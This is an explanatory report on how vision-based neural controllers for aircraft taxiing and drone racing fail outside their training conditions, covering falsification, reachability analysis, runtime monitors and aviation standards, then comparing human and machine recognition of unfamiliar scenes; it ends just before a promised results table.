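Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested this by falsification, an automated search for conditions under which a system violates its requirement. They described the possible conditions in Scenic, a programming language for scenes with random elements. A toolkit called VerifAI then drew individual scenes from that description, ran each one for 30 seconds in the X-Plane flight simulator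 and scored the result. Six conditions varied:

- the aircraft's starting position, up to 8 metres left or right of the centreline
- its starting distance along the runway, up to 2,000 metres
- its starting direction, up to 30° off
- the time of day, from 6 a.m. to 6 p.m.
- the type of cloud, from clear to stormy
- the amount of rain, with none in two-thirds of the runs

An aircraft that starts 8 metres off the line has already broken the 1.5-metre rule, so Fremont and colleagues relaxed it for these runs. The aircraft had ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and then had to stay there. Under this rule, the score for a run is

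ρ = 1.5 − D,

where D is the aircraft's greatest distance from the centreline, in metres, after the tenth second. A positive score is a pass. An aircraft that strays 2 metres scores −0.5 and one that ends up 31.5 metres away scores −30, so the score separates near misses from disasters.

Boeing didn't initially tell the university researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. They later learned the details, trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, which produced the published figures. In just over 4,000 random runs, TaxiNet met the relaxed requirement 55.2% of the time and left the runway entirely in 9.1% of runs. These figures don't predict its performance in ordinary taxiing, which seldom begins 8 metres off the centreline at a 30° angle. But the researchers had chosen starting conditions from which the aircraft could always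 reach the centreline in time, so every failure was avoidable.

### The aircraft's own shadow

Plotting the scores against each condition showed that TaxiNet did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, and in the images the crossing hid both the centreline and the edge markings. In aviation terms, a starting distance of 1,450 metres is nominal, because it is far from either end of the scale from 0 to 2,000. TaxiNet estimates its position from one image at a time, so it could not use earlier images to work out where the hidden line was. A pilot would presumably keep going straight until the line reappeared.

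The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 a.m. TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did worse under the clear sky. The runway is bright and sharp at 2 p.m., and brightness wasn't the problem, because TaxiNet did very well at noon. Fremont and colleagues compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow appears in the images shortly after noon and moves across them during the afternoon. The shadow is much fainter under clouds.

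To test this explanation, the researchers removed the clouds, kept the starting position fixed and varied only the time of day. They ran one set of simulations with X-Plane's shadows on and another with them off. Performance fluctuated strongly through the afternoon when shadows were on, but the fluctuations disappeared when they were off. The researchers had originally varied a tyre mark on the runway too, but dropped it because it had hardly any effect.

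To find out whether the network or the controller had caused the failures, Fremont and colleagues repeated the failed runs using the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. Every run passed, so the controller was sound and the network's estimates had caused all the failures.

### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues next trained new networks on images generated from their own Scenic description, which deliberately covered a wide range of light, weather and positions. They used as many images as the original training set contained.

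| Training images | Met the relaxed requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, conditions drawn at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, more images from weak spots | 86% | 0.5% |

The evenly spread training set produced the best general version of the network. It kept more aircraft on the runway than random draws did, possibly because random draws leave clumps and gaps in the conditions covered, although luck in training could account for part of the difference. The new networks performed consistently at all hours and under every type of cloud, but they still failed at the intersection.

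For the last network in the table, Fremont and colleagues took half of the images from the stretch around the intersection, up from a fifth, and included more from the start of the runway. Aircraft near the intersection then rarely left the runway, but they typically still strayed several metres from the centreline. The targeted network did worse than the general ones along the rest of the runway, probably because the total number of images stayed the same, so other stretches supplied fewer. The stretch from 400 to 1,200 metres, for instance, supplied 10% of the images, down from 40%.

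Adding images to the training set also gave mixed results. When the researchers continued training the randomly drawn version with 20% more general images, its pass rate rose from 82% to 85%. When the extra 20% all showed the intersection, the rate fell to 73%. Training on more examples of a known failure can therefore make a network worse overall, which complicates the usual advice to find rare cases and train on them.

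VerifAI could also locate the weak spots without anyone studying the plots. In one mode, it uses the scores of earlier runs to choose later ones, as does adaptive stress testing. After about 1,200 runs, it was drawing 95% of its starting positions from the stretch between 1,200 and 1,600 metres. People still had to look at the map to see why the weak spots were there. Even the best network failed 14% of the time, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system.

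### Right answers from the wrong feature

A network that fails when conditions change may be relying on a shortcut, the subject of Robert Geirhos and colleagues' *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

Suppose that in every training image the centreline happens to be the brightest stripe on the tarmac. A network could learn to measure its position from the line in the middle of the runway (rule A) or from the brightest stripe (rule B). Both rules give the right answer for every training image, so training may produce either one. Testing on new images from the same runs doesn't help, because the difference in accuracy between the two rules can never exceed the share of test images on which they disagree:

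|accuracy of A − accuracy of B| ≤ share of images where A and B differ.

If the centreline is the brightest stripe in every test image, the two networks get identical scores. If another stripe is brighter in one image in 1,000, a 10,000-image test will show at most ten extra errors, which a developer could easily dismiss as noise. All ten might come from the same spot on the same runway, where an aircraft using rule B would steer incorrectly every time.

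High accuracy on familiar images therefore doesn't show which features a network relies on. Finding out requires changing one feature and keeping the rest the same, as Fremont and colleagues did with the shadow. Their test showed that the shadow affected the network's estimates, but not that the network had learned a shortcut, because an unfamiliar shadow could disturb the estimates even if shadows had never been a useful clue in training.

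### Working backwards from the edge of the runway

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) give a clearer example in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*. They studied a different TaxiNet network, trained by Katz and colleagues, which steered a simulated Cessna at 5 metres a second. They worked out every starting position from which the aircraft would eventually leave the runway, rather than trying positions at random.

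The method is called reachability analysis. Let x be the aircraft's state, meaning its sideways position, its distance along the runway and its direction, and let l(x) be its distance from the runway's edge, which is negative once it has left. Let V(x) be the smallest value of l during the rest of the run. Then

V(x) = min[l(x), V(x′)],

where x′ is the state a moment later, after the controller has acted on the network's estimate. If V(x) is negative, the aircraft will leave the runway. The calculation starts at the end of the run and moves back one step at a time.

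Chakraborty and Bansal divided a 150-metre stretch into a grid of about a million states and rendered one image for each. Many paths pass through the same state and can use the same image, so the analysis took 6.5 hours. Simulating a separate run from every state would have taken an estimated 67.5 days.

The set of failing states was larger on the right of the centreline than on the left, because the camera on the right wing sees less of the runway from there. The set was also unexpectedly large around 110 metres along the runway. The researchers followed one aircraft from that region and found that the network was treating a painted marking at the side of the runway as the centreline. The controller steered accurately towards that marking until the aircraft left the runway.

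They then covered the marking in the image with a patch the colour of the runway, and the aircraft taxied successfully. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Pasting the bright morning version of the marking into a night image made the network's error large again, and dimming the marking reduced the error. This looks very much like rule B, although nobody has shown what rule the network uses. But at 190 metres along the runway, the real centreline was too dim for the network at night, and an aircraft that taxied safely in the morning ran off after dark.

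A random search needed 145 simulations on average to find the side-marking failure once. At that rate, 4,000 random runs would contain about 28 examples, and a researcher would have to pick them out from the failures with other causes.

### Why one image at a time is not enough

Developers often test a vision network by measuring its error on each image separately. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) compared that approach with reachability analysis on five runways, under several combinations of light and cloud. The two methods sometimes disagreed because the aircraft recovered from some large errors, while small errors in other states led it off the runway.

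The controller's formula helps to explain this. It sets the aircraft's turning rate to

u = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ),

where p is the estimated offset in metres and θ the estimated angle in degrees. Suppose the estimated angle is wrong by 30° in a single image. The system processes about 33 images a second, so the next image corrects the steering almost at once. Now suppose the angle is wrong by only 5°, but in every image. The aircraft stops turning when 0.74p equals 0.44 × 5, so it settles about 3 metres from the centreline, twice the distance Boeing allowed. A test that flags errors above 10° would catch the harmless mistake and miss the other one.

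Average accuracy can also hide how poorly a TaxiNet network performs near the runway's edges. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) tested one on 11,108 images supplied by Boeing. They divided the runway's width into five bands and recorded how often the network put the aircraft in the right one. It was right for 84% of the images in the central band but only 25% and 36% in the two outermost bands. The researchers attribute this to training images that mostly showed an aircraft following the centreline. An imitation-trained planner has the same gap in its data, and both systems are least reliable when they most need to correct their course.

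Păsăreanu and colleagues used these error rates to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway. In their model, the error at each step is random and independent of the last. Real errors can persist from one image to the next, which can make an accident much more likely. If one image in ten is misleading and an accident requires ten misleading images in a row, independent errors would cause one in every ten billion tries, but a single misleading marking that stays in view for ten images would be enough. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation also assumes that conditions in use match those in the test images.

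### Warnings while the aircraft is moving

If developers can't find every failure in advance, the aircraft could carry a monitor that detects failures as they develop. One common design uses several networks and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Chakraborty and colleagues tried this with five versions of TaxiNet. In some dangerous states all five gave similar wrong answers, and in some safe ones they disagreed. Networks trained on the same images can learn the same shortcut, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

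A monitor trained on the failures found by reachability analysis did better. When it raised an alarm, the aircraft slowed down, and it could stop if the alarms continued. This cut the share of starting states that led off the runway from 26% to 15%. The monitor generalised less well to San Francisco's runway, which was not in its training data. Under a clear evening sky, it caught 99.9% of the dangerous images there but misclassified 28% of all images, and almost all of these errors were false alarms. It also missed failures caused by yellow lines, because none of its training runways had them.

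Engineers also learn little about one network by fixing another. The aircraft's shadow, which disturbed the network that Fremont and colleagues tested, did not significantly affect this one. Retraining this network on its own failures shrank the set of failing states by 20%, but made it worse from some positions on an Atlanta runway. It also failed on that runway at a point where another runway merged from the right.

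In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) looked for changes in the images instead of errors by the network. They trained a taxiing network only on clear mornings and confirmed that the aircraft ran off the runway after the light changed from day to night, or after the camera was tilted slightly. Their monitor takes one image from each new taxi run and one from an earlier run, and a second network guesses which is newer. If conditions haven't changed, this second network can be right only half the time, however good it is.

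The monitor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.46 after each correct guess and by 0.54 after each wrong one, and raises an alarm at 100. If nothing has changed, the probability of a false alarm is at most 1%. In the evening, the alarm came after 14 runs on average, even though the early evening images looked very similar to earlier ones. The fastest possible alarm takes 13 correct guesses in a row, so the second network was detecting the change almost perfectly. This minimum also means that a single aircraft gets no warning during its first dozen runs in new conditions. Luo and colleagues intend the method for gradual changes across many runs, not sudden events such as an intersection.

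### Proofs about taxiing, and cameras for landing

Researchers still use TaxiNet as a test problem for formal verification, in which a program tries to prove that a system meets its requirement for every input in a defined set. Camera images make this difficult because nobody can define exactly which arrangements of pixels are possible views of a runway. Katz and colleagues avoided this problem by putting an image generator in front of the network. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark built on this combination, which has only four inputs: the aircraft's offset, its angle and two numbers that account for other variation in the image.

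*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also uses taxiing as a case study, but attempts a proof only for emergency braking, which it calls the benchmark that "remains open". Even if taxiing is solved, a proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce. If the generator never produces images with a crossing runway or the aircraft's shadow, the proof doesn't apply to those situations.

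Recent work on landing uses a different design. The camera is meant as a backup when satellite navigation or the airport's radio landing beams are unavailable. According to *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026), a network finds candidate runways in the image and marks key points on each, such as the corners. The system keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, matches its points to the runway's surveyed coordinates and uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position.

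This design allows a check that TaxiNet lacks. Four corners give eight image coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have only six unknowns, so a badly misplaced corner will usually be inconsistent with the others. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a system that estimates its own uncertainty and rejects faulty outputs during flight. Such a check can't catch every error. If the network detects a parallel runway of the same size, the four corners will be consistent with each other but give the wrong position. *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) explains that landing systems can also combine the camera's estimate with other sensors and earlier estimates. This could keep an aircraft on course across a short gap in the markings.

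The published evidence is still limited. *LARD 2.0* (2026), which provides datasets for training and comparing landing systems, concludes from earlier studies that landing by vision alone is technically feasible. But those studies typically used private data or a single simulator, and rarely detailed the conditions their systems were designed for. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a test included anything like TaxiNet's intersection.

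### Standards for learned components

Aviation standards for learned software are still being developed. SAE International, which publishes engineering standards, and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the subject in 2019. Its first document, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, analysed why developers can't rely on existing standards for AI in safety-critical systems.

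A neural network fits those standards badly. The main software standard, DO-178C, requires developers to trace code to requirements and, for critical software, to show that their tests exercise all of the code. A network performs nearly the same multiplications for every image, so one picture of an empty runway can exercise nearly all of its code. And no single number in the network corresponds to a requirement such as "ignore the aircraft's shadow".

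The committee's main project is a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, for developing and approving aircraft systems that use machine learning. A draft opened for comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE to the US aviation regulator, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing the final version. EUROCAE lists June 2027 as the target for two companion reports, one with supporting information and one on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error.

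ED-324, a process standard, governs how developers work and what evidence they produce, so its value will depend partly on whether they identify the right conditions to test. The shadow was not one of the six conditions that Fremont and colleagues varied. They discovered it because two of those conditions, the time of day and the clouds, determine where the shadow falls and how dark it is.

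## Racing drones against human pilots

Drone racing allows a comparison that the TaxiNet experiments did not make, because a learned controller and an expert human pilot can fly the same course in similar aircraft. Human pilots steer small four-rotor drones through a series of square gates, sometimes at more than 100 km/h, while watching live video from the drone in a headset. In June 2022, an autonomous drone called Swift raced three human champions on a purpose-built course in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's *Drone race*. Swift won most of the races, but both it and the champions had prepared for that course.

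### How Swift learned the course

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with two parts. The perception part estimates where the drone is by tracking its movement with a camera and motion sensors. A neural network finds the corners of the gates in the camera images, and software compares them with a map of the course to correct the estimate.

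The other part is the control policy, a small neural network. It takes in the drone's estimated position, speed and orientation, the corners of the next gate, and its own previous command. It outputs the total thrust and the rates at which the drone should rotate, which a human pilot also controls.

Kaufmann and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The policy earned rewards for getting closer to the next gate, keeping it in view and flying smoothly, and penalties for hitting a gate or leaving the course. Training ran 100 simulated drones in parallel for a total of 100 million steps and took 50 minutes on a workstation. Because the policy's own steering determined what happened next, it practised correcting small errors, which planners trained only on expert recordings don't get to do.

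### Correcting the simulator with 50 seconds of flight

A policy that flies well in simulation can crash a real drone, because no simulator is exact. Air pushes on a fast drone in ways the simulator's equations don't fully capture, and motion blur makes the drone's estimate of its position drift. Kaufmann and colleagues measured both errors on the real course by flying three runs, about 50 seconds in total, while external motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's true position.

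To correct the physics, they calculated the difference between the real and the simulated acceleration at each recorded moment. For any new moment in the simulator, the software looked up the five most similar recorded moments and used their differences, r₁ to r₅:

corrected acceleration = simulated acceleration + (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅)/5.

If the simulator predicts an acceleration of 20 m/s² and the real drone's acceleration was about 1 m/s² lower at five similar moments, the corrected value is 19 m/s². The position errors were more random, so the researchers fitted a statistical model that could generate many plausible patterns of drift. They then trained the policy for another 20 million steps in the corrected simulator.

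Kaufmann and colleagues tested this correction in simulation, comparing Swift's corrected policy with an uncorrected policy, a policy trained under randomly varied conditions and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed fastest path. All four completed the course under ideal conditions, and the conventional controller was the fastest. With realistic aerodynamics or realistic position errors, only the corrected policy completed a lap, and its times were only slightly slower. Swift had an advantage in this comparison because only its method used real flight data. The other methods got further round the course when they were given the same model of position errors, but only Swift's method completed it reliably.

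However, the correction is specific to the course. The software can always find five recorded moments, but the correction may be wrong if the drone's situation is unlike any of them. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the errors depend on the surroundings, the drone, the track and the sensors.

### Twenty-five races against three champions

The course had seven gates and a 75-metre lap, and each race lasted three laps. The champions had a week to practise. Their drones had the same weight, shape and motors as Swift.

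| Opponent | Races | Won by Swift | Won by the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 10 |

Swift's wins alone are weak evidence that it was better, because an evenly matched racer would do at least this well about one time in five. The times are stronger evidence. Swift's fastest race was half a second quicker than the best human time, which Vanover set, and on single laps the gap was about 0.16 seconds. Over hundreds of laps, Swift was also faster on average and more consistent, although the pilots didn't try to go as fast as possible on every lap.

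Of Swift's ten losses, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate and only two from being slower. Swift could not detect its opponent, and it always flew for the fastest expected time, whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead can instead slow down to avoid a crash.

Swift had motion sensors, while the pilots couldn't feel the drone's acceleration. It also responded in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots. However, the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023), another learned policy beat the same three champions in separate time trials, but motion-capture cameras gave it near-perfect position data. Swift's races were a fairer test because Swift had to work out its position on board.

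### Changed lighting and flying on after a crash

Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the course looks different from how it looked during training, for example under different lighting. They describe human pilots as robust to such changes, but report no experiment in which both sides flew under altered lighting. NEDO, a Japanese government research agency, reported in an account of the races that the drone couldn't cope when, for instance, the room was too bright, and that the pilots were more adaptable. This evidence is anecdotal because NEDO gave neither the number of flights nor the brightness levels. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that training the gate detector in more varied conditions would help, which is plausible but untested in their study.

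Kaufmann and colleagues also point out that a human pilot can crash at full speed and, if the drone still works, carry on and finish the course, which the race rules allowed. Swift had no training for this because each simulated run ended as soon as the drone hit a gate. Gate collisions caused four of Swift's losses, but Kaufmann and colleagues don't report how often a champion recovered from a similar impact.

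### Abu Dhabi, April 2025

In Zurich the researchers had controlled the hardware, the track and the conditions. The organisers chose all three for the A2RL championship in Abu Dhabi on 11 and 12 April 2025, as TU Delft emphasised after its team won. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. The drone carried one forward-facing camera and motion sensors, and the rules prohibited motion capture at every stage, including preparation. Each race was two laps of an indoor course with 11 gates.

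Teams received track maps and training data in advance, according to *Autonomous Racing League 2025 (A2RL)*, a page by MRS, one of the competing groups. The Delft drone located itself by matching gate corners to a map of the track. Its team trained several controllers for the course, including some during the event. They trained the fastest one in a simulator with two gates made narrower than the others, presumably so that it would stay farther from the edges of those gates.

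The drone won three knockout heats against human world champions:

| Heat | Delft drone | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter-final | 17.18 s | No time |
| Semi-final | 16.59 s | No time |
| Final | No time | No time |

The third-place race lists times for both sides, so "no time" probably means that a drone didn't finish. If so, none of the three champions completed a race against the Delft drone, and the Delft drone won the final without finishing either. It was still clearly fast, since the quicker of the two human pilots in the third-place race took 19.14 seconds. However, human pilots beat several other AI teams. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025) reports that one competing system reached only 43.2 km/h in the main time trial. The Delft drone reached about 100 km/h on the course.

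Unlike Kaufmann and colleagues, the Delft team dealt with the gap between simulation and reality by randomly varying most of the simulated drone's physical properties, many of them by 40 or 50%, so that the network learned to fly many slightly different drones. The real drone completed its fastest lap even though the measured forces sometimes differed from the basic model by more than 30%. Randomisation had failed in the Zurich group's simulated comparison, so its success probably depends on which properties the developers vary and by how much.

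Simulation predicted the Delft drone's lap times well but not its crash rate, because the simulator didn't accurately reproduce errors in the vision system. One such error came from a cable that corrupted the camera images. The drone once completed the course with half its images corrupted. In a flight with 75% corrupted, it flew more than 25 metres without a usable image, passed one gate and hit the next. The position software helped the drone cope with corrupted images by rejecting corners that didn't fit and estimating its movement until a good image arrived.

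Bahnam and colleagues report that the drone's camera sat on a flexible mount and that an impact could change the camera's angle, which helps explain why recovery after a collision is hard. If the camera turns by 2°, a gate 10 metres away appears about 35 centimetres from where it should, nearly half the distance from the centre of the opening to its edge. After a crash, the team corrected such shifts by flying the course with a slower controller and recalibrating from the recorded images. A human pilot would probably notice the tilted picture and adjust within seconds, though nobody measured this in Abu Dhabi.

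The system also depended on gates being rectangular and could not detect other drones. In a race among four AI drones, it ran into a slower one while overtaking and finished third.

### A human win in January 2026

At the next Abu Dhabi championship, on 21 and 22 January 2026, a human pilot beat the fastest autonomous drone. TII Racing's drone, which had recorded a time of 12.03 seconds, lost a best-of-nine final to MinChan Kim, whom the organiser, A2RL, describes as a world champion. Bernama reported that the drone lost the last race when it hit a gate and failed to recover. Kaufmann and colleagues had described this weakness in Swift, but TII's drone was a different system and may have failed for another reason, such as damage.

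Kim's win doesn't show that he was better than the AI at handling unfamiliar situations. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, writes that Kim knew the course by heart and waited for the AI drone to make a mistake. The series was close until a single collision decided it.

Researchers sometimes design tests to remove the effects of unfamiliarity. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports races between learned policies and a champion-level pilot under a protocol meant to keep "track unfamiliarity" from hurting the pilot's results. The best single laps were almost equal, at 5.10 seconds for the policy and 5.19 for the pilot. The protocol is sensible for comparing racing skill, but the results don't show how either side would handle an unfamiliar course.

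### One extra gate

Some researchers have tested learned policies on changed courses, mostly in simulation. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) took a policy trained on a single figure-of-eight course and added one gate on the path it already flew, so the drone didn't need to change its route. It passed through the new gate, became unstable and crashed.

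The policy's inputs help explain this. It receives the next gate's position relative to the drone, and the following gate's position relative to the next gate. Suppose the next gate is normally 8 metres ahead at some point on the lap. If an extra gate is added halfway to it, the drone is in the same place at the same speed, but the input becomes 4 metres. The policy never had that combination in training, and its training did not require it to learn the general rule of flying through whatever gate comes next. Another policy, trained on a course that began with a right turn, turned right on a new course where that was wrong.

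Green and colleagues then trained a policy on many courses at once. Training on four courses in succession had not worked, because the policy lost the ability to fly each course as soon as training moved to the next. They therefore ran 96 simulated courses in parallel and replaced a course when the policy stopped improving on it. They tested the result on 40 unseen courses:

| Policy | Unseen courses completed |
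|---|---|
| Trained on one course | 0% |
| Earlier method that varies the course during training | 2.4% |
| Trained on many courses, steering from images | 60.8% |
| Trained on many courses, given exact positions | 69.8% |

The version of the general policy that was given exact positions was about 15% slower on four well-known courses than policies trained for each course. It also flew all four on a real drone without crashing, but motion capture supplied its position, so these flights didn't test whether a camera-based system could handle a new place. The image-based version flew only in simulation, where the next gate always appeared brightest.

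The 40 test courses were also fairly similar to the training courses. The same program generated all the training courses and 31 of the test courses by drawing smooth closed curves and placing gates along them. This is generalisation in EASA's narrow sense, which means good performance on new examples from the same distribution. Green and colleagues haven't tested moving gates, new obstacles or very different kinds of course.

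The policy in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Quadrotor Racing with Random Obstacles* (2026) coped with randomly placed obstacles and slightly moved gates, but failed on new layouts. In *Strategizing at Speed* (2026), a policy trained on four courses raced successfully on unseen ones in simulation, though slightly less well than policies trained specifically for those courses. Teams still usually prepare for a particular competition course, which takes days to weeks according to *Factored Diffusion Policies* (2026).

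### What a practised course can test

Even on a fixed course, laps vary a little because the battery weakens, the drone enters a gate slightly off centre, or an opponent stirs up the air. A controller that finishes races at 100 km/h must therefore be good at correcting small deviations. But a good time on a practised course doesn't show whether a policy has learned to fly through gates or has only learned a single sequence of turns. Green and colleagues' extra gate shows how large the difference can be.

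The champions had practised too, so their times don't measure how well people adapt either. Green and colleagues write that human pilots, expert or not, can usually complete a new course on their first attempt without crashing. That seems likely, but they cite no measurements. There is good evidence that learned controllers can outfly champions on a practised course, but the claim that they handle situations outside their training worse than people do is based on failures by the controllers and general statements about the pilots.

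In a direct test, researchers would give human pilots and a general policy a map of an unfamiliar course and count how often each completes it on the first attempt. If pilots succeeded 90% of the time and the policy 70%, researchers would need roughly 60 first attempts on each side to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Each pilot has only one first attempt per course, so the test would require many pilots or many courses, and probably many spare drones.

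## How people recognise and respond to unfamiliar scenes

Drone researchers believe that human pilots can usually fly a new course at the first attempt, and drivers seem to have a similar ability. A driver who has never seen a rolling roadblock may still slow down and stay behind the police car. One explanation is intuitive pattern matching, in which the scene resembles others in the driver's memory and a response that worked before comes to mind at once. If people do only this, a neural network with enough varied training data should eventually match them. The rival explanation is that people also reason about how objects move and what other people are trying to do, which would let them act sensibly in a scene unlike any they remember.

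### Physics, psychology and causes

In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) argue that people build models of what causes what. They contrast this with pattern recognition, which finds features that predict an answer. A person with a causal model can explain a scene, imagine how it would change if one thing were different, and plan accordingly.

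Some of this knowledge appears by two months, when infants expect objects to persist, move along smooth paths and not pass through one another. Lake and colleagues call this intuitive physics. Before they can speak, infants also expect other people to have goals and pursue them efficiently, which is the start of intuitive psychology.

One of their examples shows why a list of cues might not be enough. Person A walks towards a box and person B blocks the way. The simple rule that anyone who blocks another person is hostile gives the usual answer. But if the box contains something harmful and A doesn't know, B is helping. If A knows and wants the box anyway, B is being paternalistic. A system based on cues needs a new exception for each version, whereas a person who considers what A and B each know and want can handle them all. Similarly, a driver who asks why a patrol car is weaving across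 the freeway can guess that the officer wants everyone to stay back.

Lake and colleagues expected this kind of reasoning to matter most in driving conditions "for which there is little relevant training data", and gave unusual construction zones as an example. Ten years later, Waymo recalled its cars for entering construction zones. The recall fits their prediction but doesn't prove their explanation, because a pattern-matching system with too few examples would fail in the same places.

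PhysNet, a neural network, learned to predict whether a tower of blocks would fall. It was as accurate as people on photographs of real towers and more accurate on computer-generated ones. But it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to answer this one question, and only for towers of two to four blocks. People can also predict which way a tower will fall, or what would happen if someone glued two blocks together or replaced one with a lump of lead.

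Lake and colleagues also compared people with networks on Frostbite, a video game in which the player jumps between ice floes to build an igloo. Two of the researchers beat a published human expert's average score after at most 20 minutes of practice, while the best networks did worse after almost a thousand hours. Two motivated scientists are a small sample, but the difference in practice time is large. A person can also switch immediately to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score or only just beating a friend, whereas the researchers argued that a network of that type would need retraining for each one.

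People understand a new scene in a fraction of a second. Lake and colleagues don't claim that people reason through everything, and they suggest that fast pattern recognition can learn to predict the results of slower reasoning. An experienced driver may have worked out years ago why a child could follow a ball into the road, and now brakes at the sight of the ball without repeating that reasoning.

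### Experience and precedent

The Frostbite comparison is open to the objection that the network started from nothing, while the adults had decades of experience with objects, goals and other games. Lake and colleagues accept this and say their point is that people never start from scratch. They take no firm position on whether evolution or experience supplies people's early knowledge.

Hansen, Lampinen and colleagues argue in *Building on prior knowledge without building it in* that general learning could supply all the prior knowledge people bring to a new task. A chess student learns from the result of a game, but also from predicting the opponent's moves, explaining positions and hearing a teacher's comments. One game therefore provides many lessons, and what the student learns has to work for all of them. Similarly, a neural network that had learned to translate between several pairs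 of languages could also translate between a pair it had never practised. Hansen and colleagues add that writing is too recent an invention for evolution to have prepared people specifically for reading. The same reasoning applies to recognising traffic cones, which are more recent still.

In *Theories or fragments?*, Chater and Oaksford doubt that people's knowledge of physics or psychology is orderly enough to count as a theory. Most people feel they understand how a fridge stays cold, but can offer only fragments when they try to explain it. Their intuitions also contradict one another. Chater and Oaksford compare human knowledge to case law, in which a judge decides each new case by linking it to earlier ones. On this account, memories of flashing lights, of an officer with a raised hand and perhaps of a teacher holding back a class would be enough for the driver at the roadblock, who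 would not need a theory of police behaviour.

Both accounts predict that the driver will stay back from the roadblock, so this example can't settle the disagreement. Mistakes might be more informative. Chater and Oaksford point out that people expect heavy objects to fall faster than light ones even in a vacuum, which makes sense if they are extending everyday examples but not if they are deducing from correct physics. But Lake and colleagues describe intuitive physics as approximate and incomplete, so their account allows for this error too. In their reply, *Ingredients of intelligence*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2017) said they would rather find ways past these old debates than take sides in them.

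Still, all of these researchers reject the simplest form of pattern matching, in which a person finds the most similar remembered scene and repeats the earlier response. Even the case-law account depends on flexible, often abstract links between cases that look different. For developers, the disagreement is mainly about whether to build in knowledge of objects and intentions or to design richer training from which a network could learn it.

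### A school bus on its side

Recognising an object comes before reasoning about it, and researchers can directly compare people and networks on this step. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested how well networks recognise familiar objects from unfamiliar angles. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects that matter in traffic, including a school bus, a fire truck and a traffic light, against a plain background. They gave the images to Inception-v3, a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories.

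The network named objects correctly 83% of the time when they were shown in common views. The researchers then rotated each object at random in three dimensions, moved it around the picture, and placed it nearer or farther away. For the median object, the network was right in 3.09% of these images. Changing the lighting made little difference. The wrong answers covered 990 of the 1,000 categories. Turning a correctly recognised object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could produce an error.

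The 3% figure exaggerates the problem for driving, because random rotation leaves a bus upside down as often as upright. Distance also lowered the score, since most correct answers came from images with the object close to the camera. But buses do overturn, and the network also failed on real photographs of objects in odd poses. A driving system doesn't need to name an overturned bus correctly as long as it detects a large solid object in the road, and lidar may help with that. Alcorn and colleagues did not measure how well people did on the same images.

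After retraining on data that included the difficult images, the network still did poorly on other objects of the same types in odd poses. Training on images of one fire truck from below apparently didn't help it much with another. Alcorn and colleagues suggested that future networks might need better information about three-dimensional shape.

### Forty milliseconds to look

In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 everyday objects upright and in unusual poses, producing 147 images. They asked 24 people to choose between two names for each object they saw. Half of the participants saw each image for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. A flickering pattern then replaced the image to interrupt further visual processing. All participants later saw the same images again with no time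 limit and took two seconds on average to answer.

Five vision networks and seven models that handle both images and language made the same choices. Because guessing gives the right name half the time, the raw scores flatter anyone who recognises little. If a viewer recognises a share k of the objects and guesses the rest, the accuracy is

a = k + (1 − k)/2, so k = 2a − 1.

The last column below applies this correction to the published scores.

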